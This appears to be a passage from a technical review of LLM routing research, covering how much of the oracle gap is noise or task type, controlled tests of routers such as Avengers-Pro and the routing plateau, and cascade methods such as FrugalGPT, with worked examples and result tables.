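Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models from seven developers on 294 questions in August 2026, then repeated the run unchanged. Both runs used temperature 0, which is meant to minimise randomness. Even so, 221 of the 4,116 marks (5.37%) changed, 115 from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right. Coding questions accounted for 73 of the changes and arithmetic for only one. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32.

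The oracle's lead over the best single model was more stable than the individual marks. It was 31 questions in the first run and 25 in the second. When Lee gave a model credit only if it was right both times, the lead was 29 questions, or 9.9 points.

Two runs cannot remove all the luck, however. If five models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the probability that at least one of them is right in both runs is 76%.

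The size of the gap was more certain than which single model was best. Across ten reasonable scoring rules, five different models came first. When Lee required two correct answers, Claude Opus 5 led Gemini 3.7 Flash by 245 questions to 244. A router's lead of a point or two over the best single model may therefore result from the choice of scoring rule.

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, found a case in which noise could account for most of the gap. They trained five copies of one small model that reads images and text, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance events during training. Each copy answered 240 geometry problems 16 times each. They counted a problem as covered if a copy's success rate was at least 10%, meaning at least two correct answers in 16 attempts. By this measure, the oracle led the best copy by 11.3 points.

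To see how much of the oracle's lead chance could produce, they shuffled the 80 marks for each problem and dealt 16 back to each copy. This keeps the difficulty of each problem but removes any real difference between the copies. Averaged over 2,000 shuffles, the oracle still led by 9.6 points. The remaining 1.7 points of its original lead were not statistically significant.

An example shows why the shuffled gap is so large. Suppose the five copies produce five correct answers to a problem between them. If the copies are equally good, each succeeds about 6% of the time, so none of them should count as covering the problem. When the answers are dealt out at random, any particular copy has a 26% chance of receiving two or more of the correct ones. There is a 96% chance that at least one copy does, in which case the oracle counts the problem as covered.

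Shuffling also spreads a real specialist's successes among the other copies, so we can't conclude that 85% of the gap is noise. In simulations with real differences, subtracting the shuffled gap from the observed one left only 14% to 35% of the true gap. The test also detected a true gap of about five points only half the time.

A second check avoids some of these issues. Cakiroglu and colleagues used eight of each copy's answers to choose the best copy for each problem, then scored the chosen copy on its other eight answers. The gap fell to 2.0 points.

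They also trained two copies more heavily on different data, one on geometry and the other on a broader set of visual mathematics problems. This time the oracle's lead was 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 after shuffling, a statistically significant difference. The method can therefore detect specialists when training has produced them.

Lu and colleagues got a more favourable result with nine models from eight developers. They collected ten new answers from each model to each of 5,000 questions and marked a model correct on a question if most of its answers were right. The oracle's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. Its lead over the best router, which had scored 68.4%, fell from 14.3 points to 13.3, so about 93% of the lead remained.

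That percentage is probably somewhat too high. Lu and colleagues did not recalculate the best router's score with the new marks, which might have raised it. Majority marking also rounds up a model's success rate. If the best model for a question is right six times in ten, the majority-vote oracle scores a full point, while a router that picks this model will be right only 60% of the time.

The table sets the four checks side by side, with gaps in percentage points.

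| Study | Pool | Attempts per question | Gap before the check | Gap after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues | 21 models, nine developers | 10 | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| Lee | 14 models, seven developers | 2 | 10.5 and 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Lu and colleagues | 9 models, eight developers | 10 | 14.3 (over the best router) | 13.3 |
| Cakiroglu and colleagues | 5 copies of one model | 16 | 11.3 | 2.0 (chosen and scored on separate answers) |

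These results are compatible. Copies that differ only in their random seed are unlikely to be good at different problems, and with a 10% threshold, two lucky answers can count as a success. Models from different developers differ in their training data, size and methods, so more of their differences should persist when they answer again. In such mixed pools, most of the measured gain did persist, although up to about a third of it may be luck that a router cannot use. For near-identical models, an operator should assume that the gap is mostly noise until a test on separate answers shows otherwise.

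### How much of the gain comes from the type of task

A router may be unnecessary even when the models really differ, because a person can assign each type of task to the model that does best on it.

Lee designed the 294 questions to test this. They cover seven task types: general knowledge, arithmetic, following instructions, extracting data, calling software tools, recognising when no tool fits, and coding. Each type has 14 questions in each of Korean, English and Hindi. In the results below, a model counts as correct on a question only if it was right in both runs.

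| Rule for choosing the model | Correct out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Best single model for everything | 245 |
| Best model for each language | 248 |
| Best model for each task type | 266 |
| Best model for each task type and language | 268 |
| Oracle | 274 |

Assigning one model to each task type recovers 21 of the 29 questions that separate the best single model from the oracle. Taking language into account as well recovers two more. That leaves six questions for a router that looks at the details of each request, and five of those are coding problems.

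Lee also built a version of the assignment that chooses a cheaper model unless the expensive one did better in both runs. It answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33 per run, while Claude Opus 5 answered 245 for $7.69.

These figures probably overstate how well fixed assignments would do on new questions, because Lee chose the models and scored the assignments on the same questions. With 14 candidates and only 42 questions per task type, some models will have won by luck. Each task type also comes from a single source, so the models may differ more in how well they handle that source's format, or in how much of its material they saw during training, than in the underlying skill.

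Lee compares the six remaining questions, 2% of the total, with the 5.37% of marks that changed between runs, and concludes that six questions are too few to distinguish from noise. Lee acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because one figure is a share of questions and the other is a share of individual marks.

The share is much smaller in the *LLMRouterBench* results, where choosing the best model for each dataset recovers about 22% of the oracle gain for the small models and 16% for the flagships. Fowler and colleagues' results are closer to Lee's. Their strongest model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 69% across the benchmarks, compared with 82.4% for the best model on each benchmark and 88.8% for the corrected oracle. If those averages cover the same questions, choosing the best model for each benchmark accounts for about two thirds of the total gain.

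Part of the disagreement comes from how luck affects each study's results. The *LLMRouterBench* oracle gets credit for any correct answer, even a lucky one, which enlarges the part of the gain that no fixed assignment can recover. Lee's small samples have the opposite effect, because they make the fixed assignment look better than it is. The mix of tasks also matters, because assigning models by task type can help only if the work includes several types and the models rank differently on them.

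Fowler and colleagues illustrate that last point with a simulation of ten models and 30 topics. The oracle's lead over the best single model was smallest when nearly all questions came from one topic and grew steadily as the topics became more evenly mixed. They assumed that each model is better at some topics than others, so the simulation shows how specialisation produces a gain, but not how specialised real models are.

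### What hindsight can and cannot show

Recorded answers are most useful for ruling out large gains from routing. If the oracle gain is small on a representative set of questions, no router will gain much on similar ones.

A large oracle gain is weaker evidence, because a question may contain nothing that indicates which model will answer it correctly. Adding a model to the pool also never lowers the oracle's score, even if the model is usually wrong and no sensible router would choose it. The oracle's score over Chen's 67 models therefore partly reflects the size of the pool.

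Like fusion and division of labour, switching models during a long task could outperform the oracle over complete attempts. On multi-step benchmarks, Fowler and colleagues kept the same model from start to finish because testing every possible sequence of models would have been impractical. They note that switching models between steps could bring larger gains than those they measured.

An operator can, however, use stored marks to work out how accurate a router has to be. Only the questions on which some members succeed and others fail matter, because every choice gives the same result on the rest. In Cakiroglu and colleagues' geometry test, the five copies disagreed in this way on 23.3% of the problems. The best copy succeeded on 51.8% of those, so a router would have to choose a successful copy on a larger share of them to beat it. Finding out whether a router can do that requires testing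 it on problems it has not seen before.

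## Controlled tests of routers

Researchers can calculate from recorded answers how much a perfect selector would gain. To measure a real router's gain, they train it on one set of graded questions and then have it choose models for another. In recent tests of this kind, the best routers beat the best single model by 0.1 to about 7 points, and mostly by less than 3.

### How a router chooses a model

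A typical router first passes the question to an encoder, a small language model that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Questions with similar meanings get similar embeddings. From the embedding, the router predicts each member's chance of answering correctly, subtracts that member's weighted cost, and picks the member with the highest result.

The router makes these predictions from recorded marks like those in the previous section. A nearest-neighbour router uses the marks directly. Suppose a pool has three members. Large is the strongest overall and the most expensive, Coder is good at programming, and Small is cheap. The operator has six graded questions, and the encoder gives each one a position with two coordinates (real encoders use hundreds or thousands).

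| Past question | Position | Large | Coder | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up a restaurant bill | (0.9, 0.1) | right | wrong | right |
| Take 15% off a price | (0.8, 0.2) | right | right | right |
| Work out compound interest | (0.7, 0.1) | right | wrong | wrong |
| Fix a loop that never ends | (0.2, 0.9) | wrong | right | wrong |
| Write a sorting function | (0.1, 0.8) | right | right | wrong |
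| Explain an error message | (0.3, 0.7) | right | right | right |

A user now asks for a script that totals electricity bills, and the encoder places it at (0.3, 0.8). The three nearest neighbours are the programming questions, at distances of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.20. Coder answered all three correctly, Large answered two and Small answered one, so the router picks Coder, even though Large has the better overall record.

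Another user asks how much an electricity bill should be. The question is at (0.8, 0.1), next to the three arithmetic questions, of which Large got three right, Small two and Coder one. If cost doesn't matter, the router picks Large. Suppose instead that the scaled costs are 1 for Large, 0.4 for Coder and 0.1 for Small, and that accuracy and cost have equal weight (λ = 0.5). Large then scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, Coder scores −0.03 and Small scores 0.28, so the router picks Small.

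With only three neighbours, one lucky answer changes a member's predicted chance by a third. Using more neighbours makes the estimates steadier but less specific to the question. With all six as neighbours and cost ignored, this router would send every question to Large.

Other routers differ mainly in how they make the predictions. Some sort the past questions into clusters and look up each member's record in the clusters nearest to the new question. Others train a neural network to predict the marks.

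### LLMRouterBench

Li and colleagues compared ten routing systems on the same models and questions. They trained each system that needed training on 70% of the questions, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this with five random splits. The table ranks the systems in the pools of 20 small and 13 flagship models, with the best single model in bold.

| Small models | Accuracy (%) | Flagship models | Accuracy (%) |
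|---|---|---|---|
| Avengers | 71.94 | Avengers-Pro | 68.58 |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.88 | GraphRouter (accuracy setting) | 67.79 |
| EmbedLLM | 71.24 | RouteLLM | 67.67 |
| GraphRouter | 70.29 | **GPT-5** | **65.96** |
| **Qwen3-8B** | **68.01** | FrugalGPT | 59.71 |
| RouterDC | 61.33 | HybridLLM | 57.56 |
| | | OpenRouter | 49.67 |

With the small models, only RouterDC scored below the best single model. With the flagship models, three systems scored below GPT-5, including OpenRouter's commercial router, which used its own pool of models. HybridLLM's low score is partly due to its settings, since it cost about a seventh as much as GPT-5 alone.

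More elaborate training made little difference. MODEL-SAT trains about 14 billion parameters, while Avengers only sorts questions into 64 clusters and looks up each model's record, yet they scored within 0.1 points of each other. Replacing Avengers' 7-billion-parameter encoder with one of 23 million parameters lowered its score by less than a point.

The routers did worst on questions that only a few models answered correctly. On the 410 test questions that three or fewer of the 20 small models solved, Avengers was right 24.6% of the time. Picking a model at random would have been right at most 15% of the time on average, so the router had learned something about which model to pick.

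Avengers-Pro scored an average of 2.6 points higher than GPT-5, but it gained on only three of the ten datasets. It gained 18.5 points on software repairs, 9.1 on SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 6.0 on ArenaHard (open-ended requests graded by another model). It lost between 0.2 and 2.2 points on each of the other seven. Without the software repairs, its average gain falls to 0.9 points.

The ArenaHard scores of some other systems look unreliable. At its cheapest setting, GraphRouter matched Qwen3-235B almost exactly on cost and on most datasets, as it would if it sent nearly every question to that model. But on ArenaHard it scored 85.1% against Qwen3-235B's 74.2%, so the two may have been graded differently. Without ArenaHard, GraphRouter's lead over GPT-5 at its accuracy setting shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.2, and RouteLLM's from 1.7 to 0.7. Avengers-Pro still leads by 2.2 points.

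Some results also suggest that routers can do more than recognise the dataset. On SimpleQA, Avengers-Pro scored 57.6%, three points above the best single model. On KORBench, a set of logic problems, Avengers scored 61.5%, against 58.3% for the best single model. Assigning one model to each dataset could not have produced either result.

### The case for Avengers-Pro

*Beyond GPT-5* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger gain in the original test of Avengers-Pro. The router sorts past questions into 60 clusters and records each model's accuracy and cost in each one. For a new question, it finds the four nearest clusters, adds up each model's scores there, and picks the model with the highest total.

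With eight models from four families, the router averaged 66.66% over six benchmarks, against 62.25% for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. The paper reports this gain of 4.4 percentage points as 7%, relative to GPT-5's score. The two cost almost the same, at $47.13 and $47.96. At another setting, the router matched GPT-5's accuracy for 27% less money.

About nine tenths of the router's net gain came from two benchmarks. It led GPT-5 by 15.3 points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and by 8.8 on SimpleQA. It scored two points lower than GPT-5 on τ²-bench, which tests models as customer-service agents.

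The ARC-AGI result needs some caution because part of the difference between the router and the single models may come from which questions each system answered. Zhang and colleagues tested the router on a random 30% of the questions, about 60 puzzles, but the single models' scores seem to cover more. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, GPT-5's 84.85% is exactly 168 of all 198 questions. Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, scored routers and single models on the same held-out questions. Their figure of 2.6 points is a safer estimate, although it comes from a different set of models and tasks.

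### The routing plateau

Lu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, with 21 routers, six encoders and five benchmarks, and found what they call a routing plateau. The five best routers on each benchmark were only 0.22 points apart on average, and the differences were not statistically significant. A plain nearest-neighbour router averaged 76.95%, just behind the leader's 77.01%. Even the best combinations of router and encoder scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

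The next table compares the best router on each benchmark, averaged over encoders, with the best single model and the oracle.

| Benchmark | Models | Best router (%) | Estimated gain over best single model | Gap to oracle | Share of oracle gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 11.3 | 1% |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.4 | 1.0 | 14.3 | 7% |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.1 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 7% |
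| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.9 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 16% |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.5 | 6.7 | 30.5 | 18% |

The gains are estimated in two ways. For RouterBench and EmbedLLM, which have the smallest and largest oracle gains (11.4 and 37.2 points), subtracting the gap to the oracle leaves gains of 0.1 and 6.7 points. For the other three, the estimates use the score of a router called TagRouter as the strongest model's score. TagRouter scored exactly the same with two or three different encoders, which would happen if it sent every question to one model, presumably the strongest. This second method also gives a gain of 0.1 points on RouterBench.

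Routing can also reduce accuracy. On RouterBench, seven of the 21 routers scored below the best single model, which scored an estimated 80.3%. One of the seven, HybridLLM, scored 71.7%.

### Why different routers reach the same score

Lu and colleagues hypothesize that routers are limited by how well they can predict correctness. In their view, a router learns which models are strong in general but has difficulty learning which one will succeed on a particular question.

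Their main evidence comes from questions that only a few models got right, which on Nine-by-30k means at most three of the nine. These made up 14% of the test but 65% of the gap to the oracle. Routers chose models in nearly the same proportions on these questions as on the whole test, usually favouring the strongest, although the correct answers were spread more evenly across the pool. The nearest-neighbour router was right on 34% of these questions. When one to three of nine models are right, a random choice is right 11% to 33% of the time, so the router did little better than chance.

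Two routers could pick different models on up to 70% of questions and still differ by only a fraction of a point in accuracy. Often both models answered correctly or both answered incorrectly. When only one was correct, each router had picked it about equally often.

Another test measures how well a router ranks the models, regardless of which one it finally picks. For each question, the test pairs every model that answered correctly with every model that answered incorrectly, and checks whether the router gave the correct one a higher score. Random ranking would succeed on half the pairs on average. The nearest-neighbour router succeeded on 67% to 89% of pairs, depending on the benchmark, and none of the trained routers beat it by more than 0.6 points. These figures are well above chance partly because a router can rank many pairs correctly just by giving higher scores to models that are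 stronger overall.

To test whether more training data would solve the problem, Lu and colleagues collected 2.8 million marks and expanded the training set from 23,027 questions to 302,371, keeping the test questions the same. They also tried a larger encoder and fine-tuning, which means training the encoder for this task instead of using it unchanged.

| Change | Average accuracy of eight routers (%) | Gain (points) |
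|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 68.14 | |
| Larger encoder | 68.27 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.56 | 0.42 |
| More data | 68.61 | 0.47 |
| More data and fine-tuning | 69.33 | 1.19 |
| All three | 69.38 | 1.24 |

All eight routers improved but remained, on average, 13.3 points below the oracle. With the extra data and the larger encoder, the nearest-neighbour router also reached 69.38% without fine-tuning.

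A gain of 1.24 points is small compared with the gap, but it is larger than the best router's initial lead over the best single model, estimated at one point. The results therefore leave open whether much more data, or data better suited to the task, would help further, but they make it unlikely that a poor choice of algorithm alone explains the plateau. Luck in the recorded answers explains only about one point of the gap on this benchmark.

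Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers more than the question, such as the start of a model's answer, because an attempt to answer can reveal difficulties that aren't apparent from the question's wording.

### Available gain and learnable gain

Chen tried four routers on the mix of four easier benchmarks, with 15 models available in mid-2026:

- A simple statistical model that used the words and subject of each question scored 90.6% on held-out questions, against 90.1% for the best single model. It captured 9% of the oracle gain.
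- A stronger model that predicted each member's correctness did slightly worse than the best single model, losing the equivalent of 9% of the oracle gain.
- A model that directly predicted which member was best lost 127% of it.
- GPT-5-mini, given each question and a summary of every model's strengths, chose the best single model every time and so gained nothing.

The third router's task was harder than it might seem because its training data must label one member as the best even when several answer a question correctly, and in those cases the label is largely arbitrary.

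Chen concludes that the question contains little information about which model will be right when the strongest ones disagree, but the trial is too small to establish this. Routing could improve the result on only 21 of the 480 questions, so the routers had very few examples of such cases. The 95% interval for the share of the oracle gain captured by the first router is −67% to 50%.

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, give a clearer way to interpret such results. They separate three quantities:

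- The oracle gain requires knowing which answers are correct.
- The available gain is the most that any router could achieve from the information it has before the models answer.
- The learned gain is what a particular trained router achieves on new questions.

If Z is the information the router receives, and p(m | Z) is the chance that member m is right given that information, the best possible router has accuracy

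A(available) = E[maxₘ p(m | Z)],

where E is the average over questions. The available gain is this accuracy minus that of the best single model. It is never negative, because a router can always choose the best single model, and it never exceeds the oracle gain. The learned gain can be negative.

A router might be given 100 questions that it cannot tell apart. Model A answers 60 correctly, model B answers 50, and at least one of them is right on 85. The oracle gain is 25 points, but the available gain is zero because the router can do no better than always choosing A. The available gain rises if the router can distinguish the 50 questions about law from the 50 about chemistry. A is right on 40 of the law questions and 20 of the chemistry questions, while B is right on 10 and 40. Sending law to A and chemistry to B gives 80 correct answers, an available gain of 20 points. A router trained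 on too few examples might learn only part of this pattern.

A failed router therefore doesn't set an upper limit on the available gain, because someone else might build a better router from the same information. Shihab and colleagues show that researchers can calculate a valid upper limit when the information has only a few possible values, such as a task label. This method doesn't work for the full text of a question, which has too many possible values.

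They also tested routers on eight open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The best router was a fine-tuned encoder that predicted separately for each model whether it would answer correctly.

| Dataset | Questions | Best single model (%) | Best router (%) | Oracle (%) | Share of oracle gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 300 | 87.3 | 88.7 | 97.0 | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 300 | 65.7 | 68.3 | 93.7 | 9.3% |
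| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 200 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 86.0 | 7.5% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 300 | 60.7 | 63.0 | 91.3 | 7.6% |

The router's gains on the four datasets correspond to only 4, 8, 3 and 7 extra correct answers. Shihab and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the best gain among three routers and the eight options of always using one model. These intervals allow for having picked the best model and the best router after seeing the results. They start at zero on every dataset and extend to between 12 and 21 points. The data therefore neither confirm that any of these routers beats the best single model nor rule out a substantial gain. They do confirm that none of the three routers captured the full oracle gain.

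### Choosing several models at once

A router that can call several models has an easier task, because only one of them has to be right. *FlexRouter* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a router to choose up to ten models that are unlikely to fail together.

Their method scores sets of models for both quality and variety. If two models have predicted qualities q₁ and q₂, and a similarity s between −1 and 1, the pair's score is

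q₁² q₂² (1 − s²).

Suppose model A has quality 0.9. Model B has quality 0.85 but is very similar to A (s = 0.95), while model C has quality 0.7 and is much less similar to A (s = 0.1). The pair A and B scores 0.06, and the pair A and C scores 0.39, so the router pairs A with C even though C is weaker than B. The router adds one model at a time and stops when the next would contribute too little. During training, it learns to avoid sets whose members all fail.

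Wei and colleagues tested the method on recorded answers from pools of 3,811 and 5,000 models. The figures below show how often at least one of the chosen models was right.

| | 3,811 models, five tasks | 5,000 models, six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong single model, for reference | 61.9% | 85.5% |
| EmbedLLM, choosing ten models | 83.3% | 98.0% |
| FlexRouter, choosing up to ten models | 86.3% | 99.1% |

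FlexRouter beat EmbedLLM, which scores each model separately, so accounting for similarity between models seems to help. The comparison with the single model is much less informative, because the system still has to pick the correct answer from ten. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these figures do not measure the accuracy of a finished system.

Guessing also inflates the figures. WinoGrande, one of the six tasks in the larger pool, gives two answer choices for each question. If ten models guessed independently, at least one would be right 99.9% of the time, slightly above FlexRouter's 99.8%.

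The router's advantage shrank when it used fewer models. On the four tasks in the larger pool that it had trained on, at least one of the models it chose was right 95.6% of the time when it chose an average of 4.25 models, and 88.3% of the time when it chose an average of 1.41. The reference models, which each gave a single answer, averaged 89.7% on the same tasks.

A well-chosen set of models is still a useful starting point for a system that checks or merges answers, but it may not help an ordinary router. Shihab and colleagues also built small pools of models that covered one another's errors, and found that better coverage did not lead to larger router gains.

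### Which pools and tasks favour a router

Routing, like assigning models by task type, helps most when the work is mixed and different models lead on different tasks. In the *LLMRouterBench* results for flagship models, software repairs make up a tenth of the average because each of the ten datasets counts equally. To show how much the mix matters, the table recalculates the results for other shares of software repairs, assuming that every model and the router keep the same accuracy on each dataset.

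| Share of software repairs | Best single model | Its accuracy (%) | Avengers-Pro (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | GPT-5 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 0.9 |
| 10% | GPT-5 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 53.7 | 4.6 |
| 100% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.3 | 35.2 | −0.1 |

GPT-5 is the best or nearly the best choice for most tasks when the workload contains no repairs, and Claude Sonnet 4 is the best choice for every task when it contains only repairs. The router helps most on mixed workloads, where each model is weak on a large part of the work.

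A router's gain also depends on its pool of models. The largest estimated gain in Lu and colleagues' tests, 6.7 points, came from the EmbedLLM pool, whose best single model scored only about 61%. This pool also had by far the most models, but Li and colleagues found that even the oracle gained little from additional models once the pool reached a moderate size. Choosing the models with the highest average accuracy gave a better small pool than choosing at random.

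A router must be trained on graded questions that resemble the ones it will receive. Most of these tests favour routers because the training and test questions come from the same datasets. If an operator's users start asking about something new, their questions may no longer resemble the graded ones. An operator who replaces a member must also run the new model on the graded questions before the router can select it appropriately.

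## Controlled tests of cascades and of strong-weak collaboration

A router chooses a model before any model has answered. A cascade gets a cheap model's answer first, and in strong-weak collaboration a strong model can help a weaker one during the task. In recent tests, both arrangements usually cost less than the strong model alone but also scored lower. Two systems did score higher than their strong member: FrugalGPT, a cascade from 2023, and a small adviser trained for one type of task.

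### How a cascade works

In a two-model cascade, a check gives the weak model's answer a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the cascade keeps the answer. Otherwise it escalates the question, returning the strong model's answer.

The score can be the probability the weak model assigned to its own answer, the output of a separate scoring model, or the level of agreement among repeated attempts. For the electricity bill, the weak model might calculate the total five times. The cascade returns the total if all five match and otherwise passes the bill to the strong model. A higher threshold sends more questions to the strong model, which costs more.

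Let d be the share of questions that the cascade escalates, w the weak model's accuracy on the questions it keeps, and s the strong model's accuracy on the escalated ones. Then

A(cascade) = (1 − d)w + ds,

cost per question = (cost of the weak model) + d × (cost of the strong model).

The cascade pays for the weak model on every question, including those it escalates.

Suppose the strong model scores 90% overall and the weak one 75%. The cascade keeps 60% of the questions.

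| | Kept questions (60%) | Escalated questions (40%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 97% | 42% | 75% |
| Strong model | 95% | 82.5% | 90% |
| Cascade | 97% | 82.5% | 91.2% |

The cascade beats the strong model by 1.2 points. It costs as much as the weak model plus 40% of the cost of the strong model, so if a weak call costs a tenth as much as a strong one, the cascade costs half as much as the strong model alone.

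On escalated questions, the cascade returns the strong model's own answer, so any gain must come from the kept ones. If v is the strong model's accuracy on the kept questions, then

gain over the strong model = (1 − d)(w − v) = 0.6 × (97% − 95%) = 1.2 points.

A cascade therefore outperforms its strong model only if it keeps more correct answers where the strong model would have been wrong than wrong answers where the strong model would have been right.

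A cascade can score below its strong model even when the weak model is nearly always right on the questions it keeps. If the strong model scored 98% on those questions and 78% on the rest, it would average 90%, but the cascade would score 89.4%. To tell whether the cascade beats the strong model, an operator has to grade the strong model's answers to the kept questions as well.

### When confidence is a good enough signal

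Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for a two-model cascade. It escalates a question when

Pr[strong model right] − Pr[weak model right] > c,

where c is the gain in accuracy that would justify the cost of a strong call. If strong calls were free (c = 0), this rule would never do worse on average than the strong model alone. A confidence threshold carries no such guarantee because it uses only the weak model's chance of being right.

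The two rules give the same trade-off between accuracy and the number of calls to the strong model if they rank the questions in the same order. This happens, for example, when the strong model is equally reliable on every question, because escalation then helps most on the questions the weak model is least likely to get right.

The rankings can differ when the strong model is a specialist. Suppose half of the questions are about law and half about chemistry:

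| | Weak model | Strong model | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Chemistry | 60% | 95% | 35 points |

If the operator can escalate only half of the questions, a confidence threshold selects the law questions, where the weak model is less reliable, and the cascade scores 57.5%. Escalating the chemistry questions instead would give 72.5%.

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify two other situations in which confidence can fail. If some answer keys are wrong at random, the weak model looks unreliable on those questions, but the strong model does no better, so escalating the questions to it wastes money. If new questions differ from the training data, the weak model's confidence may no longer match its accuracy.

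Their remedy is to train a small predictor on graded answers from both models to estimate the difference between them without calling the strong one. This worked better than confidence alone in all three situations. They studied classifiers, which pick from a fixed list of labels, but a language model's confidence in a long written answer is harder to define.

### Combining routing with a cascade

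Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, treat a cascade as a series of routing decisions. Before each call, their system compares stopping with every way of continuing. It scores each option by the expected quality of the best answer it would then have, minus a weighted cost. They prove that stopping at a fixed threshold is optimal only under narrow conditions, one of which is that the predicted quality and cost of the later models do not vary between questions.

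Their "cascade routing" also drops the fixed order of models. In an example of theirs, the weak model has an expected quality of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5, the strong one has 0.8 and 1, and cost has a weight of 0.1. Ignoring uncertainty, the options score as follows:

- weak model only: 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45
- strong model only: 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70
- both models: 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65

The system calls the strong model first, whereas an ordinary cascade would have to start with the weak one. If the strong model's answer then looks so poor that its estimated quality drops to 0.1, the system calls the weak model next, because stopping scores 0 and calling the weak model as well scores 0.35.

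To test how much these methods depend on good estimates, Dekoninck and colleagues added random noise to the true grades of eleven models on RouterBench. The scores below are averages over budgets from the price of the cheapest model to that of the most expensive.

| Method | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing models without looking at the question | 70.51 | 70.51 | 70.51 |
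| Router | 83.30 | 74.50 | 72.52 |
| Cascade with a threshold | 84.25 | 73.75 | 69.74 |
| Cascade routing | 87.30 | 77.54 | 74.24 |

With very noisy estimates, the threshold cascade did worse than a mixture that did not depend on the question. Because the scores average over many budgets, they don't show whether any method beat the strongest model.

The value of a good check was clearest on software repairs. When the system could run each repair against the benchmark's hidden tests, which real users don't have, cascade routing with ten models averaged 54.19, against 40.47 for a router. On academic questions, where the only signal was the probabilities that models assigned to their own words, cascade routing beat an ordinary router by at most a little over one point.

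### FrugalGPT and later tests

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built cascades of three models chosen from twelve commercial ones. One task was to judge from a financial headline whether the gold price was rising, falling or level, or whether the headline gave no indication. A small scoring model, trained on graded examples, read each headline with its answer and estimated whether the answer was right. GPT-J answered first, and the cascade kept its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise J1-Large answered, with a threshold of 0.37, and GPT-4 answered the rest.

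This cascade cost a fifth as much as GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate. Another setting matched GPT-4's accuracy for $0.60 instead of $33.10, and this result is the source of the well-known claim of a 98% saving. On the other two tasks, the cascade matched the accuracy of the best single model at 73% and 59% lower cost.

FrugalGPT could beat GPT-4 because a cheap model was right and GPT-4 was wrong on about 6% of the headlines. However, some of the gain may have come from training the scoring model on graded headlines from the same dataset, while GPT-4's prompt contained only eight examples. Because the scoring model reads both the headline and the answer, and there are only four possible answers, it can learn to do part of the task itself.

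Later tests with stronger models were less favourable. In the *LLMRouterBench* comparison, FrugalGPT scored six points below GPT-5 alone. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) tested FrugalGPT and AutoMix on longer tasks in which a model takes many steps and uses tools. The weak model was Gemini 3 Flash at low reasoning effort, and the strong one was Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. The test sets had 50 software repairs, 50 command-line tasks and 40 customer-service tasks, and the results are averages over three runs.

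| System | SWE-bench Verified (repairs) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | τ²-bench (customer service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash alone | 18.0% ($11.48) | 21.3% ($9.76) | 72.5% ($5.07) |
| FrugalGPT | 31.3% ($22.61) | 22.0% ($11.10) | 78.3% ($7.02) |
| AutoMix | 52.0% ($59.68) | 22.0% ($16.51) | 97.5% ($24.98) |
| Pro alone | 62.0% ($45.90) | 51.3% ($60.99) | 98.3% ($22.50) |

Both cascades beat Flash on all three sets, but neither beat Pro on any. On software repairs, AutoMix cost more than running both models on every task and still scored ten points below Pro. Pro led Flash by 44 points on those tasks, so a cascade would rarely find a correct answer from Flash where Pro had failed.

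### Chen's cascade trial

Chen, whose 2026 study covered 67 models, measured how much a cascade depends on its confidence signal. GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and agreement among the answers served as the confidence score. Its most common answer was right 74.8% of the time. The strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 92.1%.

AUC measures the quality of a confidence signal as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal has an AUC of 1 and a useless one has 0.5. In this trial, the AUC was 0.899.

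Chen compared the cascade with random mixing, which sends the same share of questions to the strong model but picks them at random. The cascade was up to 12.1 points more accurate. As Chen added noise to the confidence scores, the AUC fell to 0.510 and the advantage shrank to 1.2 points. With the threshold set on some questions and tested on others, the noise-free cascade still led by 11.4 points.

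The advantage over random mixing depends on which questions the cascade escalates:

advantage = d × [(weak model's extra errors on escalated questions) − (strong model's extra errors on escalated questions)].

"Extra" errors are those above a model's overall error rate. In the worked case, where the strong model is 90% accurate and the weak model 75%, the weak model is wrong on 58% of escalated questions and 25% of all questions, while the strong model is wrong on 17.5% and 10%. The advantage is therefore 0.4 × (33 − 7.5) = 10.2 points. If the signal is useless, the escalated questions are a typical sample, so neither model makes extra errors on them and the advantage disappears.

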